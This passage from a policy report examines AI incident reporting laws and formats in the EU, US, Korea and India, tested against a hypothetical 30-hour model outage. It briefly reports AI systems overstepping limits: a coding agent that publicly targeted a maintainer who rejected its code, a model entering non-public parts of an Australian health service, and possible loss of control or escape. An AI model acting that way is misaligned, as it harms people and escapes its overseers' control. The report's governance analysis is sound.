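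These counts cover only rules written with AI in mind. The study correctly records no AI reporting duty in Switzerland, for example, but since April 2025 Swiss law has required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks within 24 hours. An operator would have to report an attack on its AI system under that law, but an accidental failure of the same system could go unreported.

Eight of the 27 provisions use a reporting channel from another kind of regulation, such as cybersecurity, data protection or financial crime. This saves time and money, since the regulator already knows the companies and has powers over them. But these channels usually keep their original conditions for reporting. If an AI model gives thousands of people harmful advice without leaking data, going offline or prompting a suspicious payment, the older rules may not require anyone to report it.

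Korea has a general AI law with binding duties for developers, but the law creates no channel for incident reports. The reporting provision is instead in guidelines for the financial sector, which ask firms to tell their supervisor immediately about any AI incident that has happened or may happen and could grow into a systemic risk. Including incidents that have not happened yet makes the guidelines unusually good at catching near misses, but they cover only one sector, set no deadline in hours and are voluntary. Financial firms may follow them anyway, because the supervisor that wrote them also inspects the firms. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on a notice for the most powerful AI systems that might fill part of the gap.

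India spread its five provisions over several existing systems. Two of the provisions use the six-hour reporting deadline of CERT-In, the national cyber incident team, and India has named AI-assisted attacks among the events that must be reported within that time. A planned national database of AI incidents would attach no penalties to reporting, so that organisations would be more willing to share what went wrong. None of the five provisions applies to the company that built the model.

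Financial firms must aggregate incidents to find common root causes, and they must set impact tolerances, the limits on disruption that the Bank of England uses in its stress tests. Schwab and colleagues found neither requirement in the AI instruments. They also found that no instrument makes anyone responsible for combining reports from different companies. Each organisation reports on what it controls, so there is no obvious body to report a fault to when it appears in several models or harms the same people through several services.

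### Several reports on one event

Because these rules overlap, one failure can require several reports. Suppose an attacker uses a hospital's AI note-taking assistant to steal patient records, and the hospital has to shut the assistant down. In the EU, the hospital may have to send an early warning under NIS2 within 24 hours and notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. If the assistant is a medical device, its manufacturer may have to tell the medicines regulator. The cloud company that hosts it may have to file a separate NIS2 report in the country of its main EU office, which could be Ireland. Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, a breach of fundamental rights may require another report.

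Each authority wants different facts. The data protection authority asks how many people's records the attacker took, while the cyber team asks how the attacker got in. Reporting deadlines also start running at different moments, and the same event may be a "significant incident" on one form and below the threshold on another. The staff who fill in these forms are often also trying to restore the service. Under NIS2, member states are to make sure that reporting doesn't divert people from handling the incident.

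American companies have the same complaint. The Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force in 2023, run by 22 agencies. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes a 2026 panel of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The panel heard again that one incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies with different deadlines and definitions. Companies worry that CIRCIA will add to these requirements. They objected that CISA's 2024 proposal covered too many firms, would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents and did little to align the rule with others, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

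The burden on governments gets less attention. Four authorities can each hold a correct report on the hospital without knowing about the other three reports. Unless they compare reports, they may count one event four times in their statistics, or treat a fault in one widely used product as four local problems. DORA's intermediate report at least includes which other authorities the firm has told, so an official knows whom to contact.

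Overlapping reporting duties have some value, though. If the hospital decided that the incident was too small to report under NIS2, the data protection authority could still hear about the stolen records. A government that merged all these duties into one would lose that backup unless it kept the broadest reporting trigger.

### Reporting once

A single entry point would let an organisation file one report that reaches every authority entitled to it. NIS2 already encourages member states to build national entry points and to use them for data breaches too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed one for the whole EU, run by ENISA, in a proposal separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. It would cover reports under NIS2, DORA and the EU laws on data protection, digital identity and the resilience of critical organisations. It would not cover reports under the AI Act, so a company whose AI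 system caused a serious incident could still have to report it elsewhere.

The United States is trying to make its incident reporting rules compatible instead. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making CIRCIA fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CIRCIA lets a company skip its report to CISA if it already sends substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar timeframe, but only if CISA and that agency have agreed to share the information. How much work this saves will depend on how many agencies sign such agreements.

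One objection to a central portal is security. An attacker who got into a database of recent incidents across Europe would learn which hospitals and power companies were in trouble and sometimes how someone had broken in. ENISA could reduce the risk by passing reports on without keeping them, but then it could not compare them. Governments may also hesitate to send an EU agency details that touch on national security. Financial supervisors that have only recently built their DORA systems have little reason to want an extra step in the process when banks have four hours to report.

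A more basic objection is that a shared portal does not make the rules the same. If each law keeps its own trigger and deadline, a company still needs legal advice on each one, even if it files all its reports in one place. The Commission could simplify reporting more by creating a common first report for all the laws, with the details for each authority to follow later. The authorities would lose very little, because they all need much the same facts on the first day.

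The portal would help detect shared failures mainly through two small fields, a reference number that stays with the incident when it passes between authorities and the name of the supplier whose product failed. Any of these forms could include both fields now. An official who received a hospital's report could then search for others that named the same AI model. Someone would still need the legal right to run that search and the responsibility for doing it.

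## Whether reporting triggers would detect a cascade

Officials can search only the reports that organisations file, and most organisations file one only when an event meets a legal trigger. If lawmakers choose the wrong trigger, a cascade may produce no reports for officials to search.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* proposes criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Gomez and colleagues, most of whom work at the research programme Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, applied the criteria to ten incidents and compared them with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 as those rules stood in April 2026. They say nobody had tested AI escalation rules against real incidents before.

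### Eight criteria and three outcomes

The researchers started with 27 possible considerations from AI rules, incident databases and older reporting systems in fields such as finance. They kept eight as separate criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. AI causation: whether AI helped to cause the event, and how confident the assessor is.
2. Scope: whether existing rules exclude the incident, as many do for military uses.
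3. Immediate escalation: whether a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole model weights, or the developer lost control. Any of these is enough, even without confirmed harm.
4. Pattern: whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones within a set period. If so, the assessor treats the group as one incident.
5. Harm: what kind of harm occurred, and whether it reached Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale.
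6. Spread across borders: whether countries have to work together to contain the incident.
7. Irreversible harm across borders: whether permanent damage in one country affects others. The assessor checks whether people can contain the problem, regain control, restore the technology and restore society to its earlier state.
8. Near miss: whether a narrowly avoided incident revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

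Assessors escalate an incident if it meets the third criterion, or if it causes severe harm and spreads across borders. Escalation means that countries should coordinate a response. Assessors issue an alert for a revealing near miss, or for a less severe incident that matters to other countries. An alert calls for sharing information or offering help. Assessors discard everything else.

### The ten incidents

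Five incidents led to escalation. In one, hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Two involved Russian military intelligence: a group of influence campaigns that mass-produced fake news with AI, and a network of more than 280 websites that planted propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data. The other two consisted of many small harms. Users of the Grok image generator made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, and about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

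Two incidents produced alerts. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, but criminals could have done far more harm with the same access. In the other, an AI coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

The researchers discarded three incidents. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. A case about military targeting software fell outside the scope. In the third, OpenAI had allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but AI had not caused the harm.

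The criteria worked best for severe incidents with a clear beginning and an obvious role for AI. In a cascade, neither is usually apparent on the first day. In the 30-hour exercise, the hospital initially suspects its own network, so an assessor who required confirmed AI involvement would discard the hospital's report just when it could help. Recording low confidence that AI was involved would keep the report under consideration.

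### Four causes of under-detection

The first problem is that laws usually require a report only after harm is confirmed. A developer may detect the theft of a model's weights but be unable to see what the thieves do next. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before harm occurs when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. OpenAI's July breach would probably have qualified as a loss of control. The 30-hour outage would not have qualified, because engineers can restore the service. This change would therefore help more with dangerous models than with failed ones.

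Judging incidents one at a time also hides their combined harm. A single Grok image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, while millions together reach 4 or 5. SB 53 refers to "a single incident", and the AI Act has no rule for combining incidents. A cascade can look equally minor to each organisation it affects. Ten hospitals could each lose a tenth of their output for a day, and none would have much to report.

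Some thresholds are nearly impossible for a developer to measure. To apply the AI Act's fundamental rights trigger, a company would have to list every relevant legal duty, decide what would breach each one, and look for signs of a breach in its data. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. They also recommend talking through realistic incidents to find wording that people cannot apply under pressure, which would be a good use of a cheap tabletop exercise.

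The last cause is treating a continuing harm as a single event. Psychological harm from chatbots has no clear start or finish and occurs in many countries at once, so a trigger based on its presence would lead to either constant escalation or none. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting an abnormal change in the rate of harm, much as banks monitor fraud losses against a normal level. Developers would first have to agree on categories and measure them continuously. At present, OpenAI counts users with certain mental health risk factors, while Anthropic has studied conversations with the potential to disempower people, so nobody can combine their figures.

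This proposal could help detect a failure that an outage trigger would miss. Suppose an update causes a model to misplace three referrals in every hundred instead of one. Individual hospitals might not notice, but the firm that supplies the tool to forty hospitals could see the increase if it tracked the error rate across all of them.

### Who has the data

According to Gomez and colleagues, better wording would not be enough, because a trigger also needs shared definitions and data that someone holds. If countries have not agreed on what counts as psychological harm, nobody can score its severity or apply a threshold based on that score. Data can be missing even when the definition is clear. Intelligence work, journalism and independent audits revealed the Russian influence campaigns, and the researchers think that complete data sharing between AI developers would not have revealed them.

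A trigger for "a failure affecting several sectors" would have the same problem in the 30-hour outage. The provider, the payment firms and the hospital would each see only their own part, so none of them could tell that the trigger had been met.

Gomez and colleagues call one version of this problem "detection asymmetry". AI developers usually see a hazard first, but they have the least reason to report it, because a report could bring an investigation or drive customers away. Outsiders who could judge the harm do not see the event that started it. The researchers conclude that reporting should be compulsory.

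That argument is strong for near misses, which may leave no trace outside the company, but weaker for other incidents. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, and customers will notice an outage within minutes whatever the provider says. In a cascade, authorities need a report from the source to establish the cause and reports from the victims to establish how far it has spread.

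Events since July suggest that authorities are getting too little information through incident reporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research organisation, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators. In November, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU had been affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An effective reporting system would already have given the Commission much of that information.

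### How strong is the test?

The same researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently and suggest repeating the work as an exercise with a wider range of participants. If independent assessors classified the same ten incidents separately, their disagreements would show which criteria are too vague.

Two of the five escalations, the Grok and ChatGPT cases, already raise this question. Both passed the severity test once the researchers had grouped the individual harms. But when the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions, neither case reached Level 4 in any single category. Each scored Level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for adding categories together. A strict assessor would apparently have issued alerts for both. The two Russian cases are not fully separate,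 because they share an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue.

The researchers chose the ten incidents mainly to cover the four high-risk areas in the EU's Code of Practice: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. None of the ten was an infrastructure cascade. The Claude Code campaign came closest, but the hackers targeted each organisation directly, and no failure is described as spreading from one victim to another. The sample also lacks a series of ordinary outages and minor faults, so it can't be used to estimate how often the criteria would raise a false alarm.

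These weaknesses matter less for the criticism of existing laws. Readers can check in the AI Act and SB 53 that most of their triggers require harm, and the finding would hold even if half of the ten classifications were wrong.

### Borders without sectors

The eight criteria include spread across borders but not the affected sector. Gomez and colleagues considered including the sector but decided that it does not determine whether countries need to coordinate. They reason that a Level 4 incident deserves the same response whether it affects a bank or a hospital.

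This is a good reason not to rank sectors by importance, but it doesn't address incidents that spread between them. When a payment firm and a hospital fail on the same morning, that is evidence that they share a supplier and that other organisations may fail next. This evidence is available by hour 3 of the exercise, long before anyone can reliably estimate severity. Spread within one country can also overwhelm its government, although a framework for international escalation would reasonably leave that to national authorities.

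The existing pattern criterion could include the number of affected sectors as a reason to look for a common cause. The decision to leave out intent already suits cascades well, because responders often cannot tell an attack from a fault until much later.

An assessor who applied the eight criteria to the 30-hour outage would probably arrive at an alert. AI is involved and two European countries are affected, but nobody is hurt, the developer has not lost control of its model, and the damage is reversible. An alert would be useful because it would make German and French authorities aware of each other's problem without calling for a full international response.

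### The 30-hour outage under four laws

The legal test uses the facts of the exercise, in which the Californian model is down from 07:00 on Tuesday until 13:00 on Wednesday, Paris time, and nobody is injured.

| Law | Who might have to report | Words that decide it | First deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | French firm that supplies the referral tool | "serious and irreversible disruption" | 2 days for such a disruption | No report |
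| AI Act, Article 55 | Californian provider | The same definition of a serious incident | 2 days under the Code of Practice | No report |
| SB 53 | Californian provider | "death or bodily injury"; "catastrophic risk" | 15 days | No report |
| DORA | Each payment firm | Two of six thresholds for a major incident | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness | Report |
| NIS2 | Hospital, and possibly the provider | "severe operational disruption" | 24 hours | Probable report |

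The outage does not trigger reporting under the AI laws because it is reversible and has hurt nobody. Article 73 also appears to cover no systems until December 2027.

Deleting "irreversible" from the AI Act would only partly solve the problem. The Californian provider might then have to report under Article 55, but it would have two days to do so and could wait until the service was running again. Article 73 might still produce no report, because under the European Commission's draft guidance, organisations already covered by NIS2 or DORA would report only breaches of fundamental rights. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the draft the same way in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

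DORA would trigger reports much sooner. By mid-morning on Tuesday, the German payment firm has had more than two hours of downtime in a system that supports a critical service. If one payment in five fails throughout the day, the firm passes the threshold of 10% of daily transactions about halfway through the day. If it classifies the incident as major at 15:00, its first report is due by 19:00, 18 hours before the outage ends. The French firm reports to its own authority on a similar timetable.

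The hospital has a harder decision. It learns at 10:00 that the referral tool has stopped. If it immediately judges the disruption severe, its early warning is due by 10:00 on Wednesday, three hours before service returns. Staff coping with paper forms may not consider the disruption severe, but NIS2 also covers incidents that could cause severe disruption. The directive on critical infrastructure has a similar test and the same 24-hour deadline for the organisations it covers.

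Each of these reports describes a local problem. The German firm reports failed payments and the hospital reports stalled referrals, but neither has to trace the unpaid staffing agency that connects the two problems. The hospital has to flag possible effects in other countries, but to the hospital the fault appears to lie with a French software supplier.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, does not mention hosted AI models. If they count as cloud computing services under the directive, an outage of more than 30 minutes would require the Californian provider to send its own early warning within 24 hours. Authorities would then know which shared service had failed while the outage continued. This warning would be Europe's best chance of detecting the failure under current law.

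### Changing one fact at a time

If a patient dies because of a delayed referral, the AI Act starts to require reports. The Californian provider has ten days to report after learning that its model was involved. Once the high-risk rules apply, the French software firm also has ten days, unless its tool is a medical device, in which case the medical device rules cover the death instead. SB 53 still doesn't apply, because the death did not result from a stolen model, a loss of control or a catastrophe as the law defines it.

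A death would also remove most of the hospital's doubt about whether it must report under NIS2, but would add nothing to the payment firms' reports under DORA. The authorities would receive a report about one patient, probably after the outage had ended. If the patient died because a staffing agency had withheld nurses over unpaid bills, nobody might ever connect the death to a Californian model.

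A second AI provider makes the failure larger but harder to recognise. Suppose the hospital's tool runs on a rival company's model, and both models stop because they use the same cloud service. The payment firms name one AI supplier in their reports, if they name any, and the hospital names another, so an official who searches for a common model finds none. Neither AI developer has to report under the AI laws, because each outage was reversible and injured nobody. The cloud company may have to report under NIS2, and officials would see the connection if they compared its report with the others.

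Assessors could use Gomez and colleagues' pattern criterion to group these failures, but they would need information from both developers. Gomez and Machado write that sharing it requires common definitions, compatible data formats and agreements to exchange data. The developers' forms would also have to name the cloud service behind each model, since the model's name alone would mislead officials.

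Suppose engineers catch the defective update just before it stops the service. The payment firms and the hospital notice nothing, so they have nothing to report. The provider has no duty to report under the AI Act or SB 53, and under NIS2 it could only report voluntarily. Yet this is the best time to learn about the defect, before it causes harm, especially if other developers install updates in the same way. Under the eight criteria, such a weakness would produce an alert, as the exposed Moltbook database did.

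### The case for narrow triggers

Supporters of narrow triggers, including the Commission in its draft guidance, worry that authorities will receive too many reports that need no action. Staff who spend their time on minor faults may be slow to recognise a major one, and companies have to take engineers or lawyers away from other work to write the reports.

False alarms do more damage the higher they are escalated. An unnecessary report to a health authority takes up half an hour of an official's time. If a government alerts its foreign counterparts overnight to a failed update that engineers fix by morning, those counterparts may respond more slowly next time. A rumour that authorities are treating a bank's outage as an international emergency could also frighten the bank's customers.

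Companies also need legal certainty, especially when they face penalties. SB 53's thresholds of 50 serious casualties and $1 billion in damage are extremely high, but developers can understand them. A rule that covered any "concerning" behaviour would leave each company to guess what to report, and cautious companies would report far more than careless ones. Officials comparing their reports might conclude that the cautious companies were more dangerous.

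### The case for broad triggers

Arnold and Llerena reply that narrow triggers often depend on facts a company may learn only by investigating, such as whether a model deceived its developer or whether an escape shows a greater risk of catastrophe. They would instead base reporting on how much an event could change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. Evidence of deception would be enough to require a report, but a report could be required without it.

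They also point out that if a company has to report only what it finds in its own risk assessments, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has an incentive to look less carefully so that it has less to report. A trigger based on an observable event, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, is harder to avoid in this way.

GovAI would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. To encourage early and candid reports, it suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies from some consequences of what they disclose. This could make broad triggers more acceptable, though governments would have to ensure that companies could not escape responsibility for serious negligence by reporting it first.

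The July breach gives some support for broader rules. California did not consider it reportable. Bastians and Herbosch argue in the legal publication Lawfare that it was reportable under the AI Act, and OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office. One case cannot show how well the European system works in general, and Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

A broad reporting trigger can still miss an outage. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers write a "national security case" for each frontier system before release, then report any event that weakens a claim in it within 24 hours of discovering the event. This would catch many signs of dangerous behaviour long before anyone was hurt. But if the case covered only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, a 30-hour outage would not weaken any of its claims,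 even if many hospitals depended on the model.

### Volume and clusters

A high volume of reports is a weaker objection to a broad trigger when the aim is to find a cascade. As an invented example, suppose an authority receives 2,000 reports a year, of which 40 come from five shared failures with eight victims each. An official who sorts the reports by supplier and date would see eight reports about the same model on one morning, when the authority normally receives five or six reports a day in total. If the official instead read the reports one by one, they might reasonably ask for a narrower rule, because only one in 50 belongs to a shared failure.

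If a narrower trigger covered only the worst-affected victim of each failure, the authority would receive five reports from those events and see no clusters. The effort of reading reports is a good reason to use short forms and automatic sorting, but a weaker reason to exclude small incidents.

Authorities can also use different triggers for different steps. A broad trigger could require a brief notice with the time, the service affected and the supplier's name. A much narrower one could determine when officials demand a full investigation or call another country. Arnold and Llerena support this approach, arguing that lighter reports can cover a wider range of incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers how compulsory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. These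 channels would suit a hospital that has noticed something odd but cannot tell whether it is serious.

For hosted models, lawmakers could write a trigger that is broad but precise. For example, a provider might have to send a short notice whenever business customers in at least two countries lose access to a model for more than two hours. The provider could check both conditions from its own records within minutes, without knowing whether the outage had led to a death or a failed payment. A service that keeps running but gives bad answers would need a separate trigger based on a measured rise in errors, and developers have not yet agreed on how to measure such a rise.

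## How incident information crosses borders

In the 30-hour outage, a German payment firm reports to its financial supervisor on Tuesday evening, and French authorities receive reports from another payment firm and perhaps from the hospital. DORA and NIS2 provide a legal route for sharing these reports with a second EU country once someone realises that the failure has crossed a border.

The cause is in California, and neither reporting route extends there. EU law does not require the German supervisor to tell an American authority, and the Californian provider does not have to report the incident to its own state. Even if it did, German and French authorities would receive a warning only if US federal officials chose to pass it on.

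Some warnings travel informally, through phone calls between colleagues, which can be faster than any official form. National cyber response teams know each other, many through a worldwide association called FIRST, and G7 financial authorities practice contacting each other in joint exercises.

### Two common formats

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a common format for AI incident reports in February 2025. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including a public incident database and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. They argue that countries should agree on a format before they build their reporting systems, because reconciling the systems later would cost more.

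Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory. The table lists these beside seven optional criteria that could help officials trace a failure from one system or country to another.

| Mandatory | Optional, but useful for tracing spread |
|---|---|
| Title | Date of first known occurrence |
| Description of the incident | Countries where it occurred |
| How the AI system is related to it | Name and version of the AI system |
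| Who is submitting the report | Organisations that developed or deployed the system |
| Supporting material | Link to critical infrastructure |
| Severity | Breadth of deployment |
| Type of harm | Link to the interaction of several AI systems |

The two columns show the format's main weakness. A French report on stalled referrals and a German one on unscreened payments could both be complete without naming the model, its developer, the country or the date. An official would have to find the connection in the free text. The optional criterion "breadth of deployment" records how widely an organisation uses a system, which may differ from how far the harm has spread. No criterion covers the cloud service behind a model, so if two rival models failed because they shared a cloud service, the failures would still look unrelated.

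The OECD's definitions are better suited to cascades than the EU AI Act's. They include disruptions of critical infrastructure that engineers can reverse, as well as "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. The 30-hour outage would count as an incident, and the near miss two weeks earlier would count as a hazard.

Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test the format and say these authorities may make more criteria mandatory. The OECD planned to use the format for public submissions to its AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from the news. No national authority appears to have adopted it as its official form. The European Commission wanted its draft guidance on serious incidents to align with the OECD's work, but its draft template has space for only one country.

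The Financial Stability Board finished a second format, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), in April 2025. It is mainly meant to help banks that have to report one outage to supervisors in several countries, but technology suppliers and firms outside finance can use it too. FIRE covers operational failures as well as cyberattacks, so a bank could use it to report a failed AI model. Each report has sections on the reporting firm, the incident, its impact and its closure, and the firm can update it as it learns more. A machine-readable version lets supervisors compare reports by computer.

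Each authority can adopt all of FIRE, part of it or none. British regulators took FIRE and DORA into account when they proposed new incident reporting rules in December 2024, which falls short of adopting FIRE. The Financial Stability Board does not appear to have published a list of adopters.

A common format saves work when an authority decides to share a report, but neither the OECD's format nor FIRE obliges anyone to share one. Governments long ago accepted such duties for disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents.

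### How countries report outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. Each government names an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour, and that office handles notifications. The regulations, which countries last rewrote in full in 2005, sort events into three groups:

- **Always notify.** One case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza is enough.
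- **Always assess.** For cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and several other diseases, the country must work through four questions.
- **Assess if potentially international.** The same questions apply to any other event that might concern other countries, even if nobody knows the cause.

National officials have 48 hours to assess reports of urgent events. They ask whether the event has a serious effect on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it poses a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

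The questions can be answered early because none requires a confirmed cause or a death toll. Adapted for AI, they might be whether a failure was serious, unusual, likely to affect other countries, and likely to make them disconnect a service. The answer to at least two would be yes on the first day of the 30-hour outage, although the AI laws don't require anyone to report it.

The WHO can act on news stories and other unofficial reports before a government notifies it of an event. A country it asks about an event must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the country refuses to cooperate and the risk is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

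The system worked quickly in April 2009, when the United States notified the WHO of a new strain of influenza and the WHO declared an international emergency a week later. The WHO was also promptly notified of Ebola in Guinea in March 2014, but it did not declare an emergency until August. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website. The WHO asked for confirmation the next day and received a reply on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the alert system had been too slow for a fast-moving virus.

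Countries that report promptly can also suffer for it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. The regulations do little to protect countries that report, and they set no penalty for failing to do so.

### How countries report nuclear accidents

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, notes that the disaster led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had previously blocked.

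The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when a civilian or military facility releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could affect radiological safety in another country. The country where the accident happened must notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, exact location and nature of the accident, then promptly supply whatever would help others limit the damage, including the suspected cause, the size of the release, the weather and the measures taken outside the site. Each country keeps a contact point open at all times. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

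Serious accidents have been rare, so the convention has seldom been tested. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, governments complained that information had been slow to arrive, and they gave the IAEA the extra task of analysing how an emergency might develop. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no country ever reported a release. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so the duty to report may not have applied, but the episode shows that a country can ignore strong evidence from its neighbours.

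### Where the comparison with AI fails

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on both regimes and points out that they had decades to build trust and common procedures. AI leaves less time to learn from experience, and its harms rarely have clear boundaries. A cyberattack that disables a laboratory's safety systems could be both a computer incident and a biological one.

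A more practical difference is who owns the evidence. National authorities can already demand records from hospitals and nuclear plants. The logs of a hosted AI model belong to a private company, often in another country, and a government can't share them unless it has them. An international duty to share incident information would therefore need a national duty on companies to report it. Even the company may not know enough about an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest.

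The nuclear convention also assumes that an accident has an exact location. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The company was American, the affected system was Australian, and the computers running the model could have been in a third country. A treaty would have to specify which country must notify the others. The easiest rule would give the duty to the developer's home country and let an affected country report as well. Similarly, the health regulations already require a country to tell the WHO about evidence of a risk outside its territory if people or goods have carried the disease across the border.

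Secrecy about security flaws is harder to deal with. Warning people about a disease outbreak doesn't help the disease spread, but a warning about an unrepaired software flaw can help any attacker who obtains it. Some governments also keep flaws secret for their spies to use. A notice sent to nearly 200 countries would leak, so an AI treaty would probably have to let countries report an incident's effects at once and withhold the technical details until the flaw is repaired.

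### The US-China channel

The United States and China, which develop most of the leading models, have discussed a much more limited arrangement than either treaty. On 20 September 2026, after talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought other countries might follow the precedent.

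Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a channel later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both also announce a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

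Few details have emerged since. In remarks the Treasury released on 11 November, Bessent described prompt notices about serious incidents involving either country's models but gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). By 17 November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would be reportable or what should follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Bessent's main AI news from the trip was an agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working.

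| | Health regulations | Nuclear convention | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four listed diseases, or two of four criteria | A release that could matter for safety in another country | "Incidents", undefined |
| Clock | 24 hours after assessment | "Forthwith" | "Prompt", according to Bessent |
| Recipient | WHO | Affected countries and the IAEA | The other government |
| If a country stays silent | WHO can ask questions and warn others | Neighbours may detect the radiation | Nothing announced |

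The channel's most plausible use is to stop one side from retaliating by mistake. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a warning from American and Chinese experts that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving the other government minutes to decide whether it was under attack. A call explaining that a model had escaped its operators could prevent a disaster if the other side believed it.

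*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) compares the AI channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up and which can exchange messages at any hour. Arms control treaties required most of the messages those centres carried, such as notices of missile movements, so staff knew what to send and expect. When Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, most of that treaty's notifications stopped, although the line stayed open. The AI channel has no list of required messages, so each side must decide during a crisis whether an incident is worth admitting.

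The channel would help little in the 30-hour outage, which involves no Chinese model or victim. France and Germany have no equivalent arrangement with the United States for AI incidents, probably because allies assume they can call each other.

### Agreeing in advance

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to settle some of these decisions before a crisis. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and restrict access to the sensitive parts. Before the 30-hour outage, the German and French payment firms might both have filed plans to switch to the same backup model, and the authority could have asked whether that model had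 enough capacity for both.

Part of the argument comes from experiments in which players must contribute to a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When players do not know the threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapses even if they all want to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. Developers and governments might behave the same way, though they have far more ways to talk and bargain than the players did.

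Companies have reasons to resist precise plans, which limit managers' freedom and weaken their position in negotiations with regulators, while most of the benefits go to others. Mengesha suggests that openness about plans may help greatly even without legal commitments. But the proposal also includes rewards for good plans, such as lighter regulation, and bonds that a company would lose if it failed to act. Those incentives would probably be necessary, because a company can easily publish a plan it never intends to follow.

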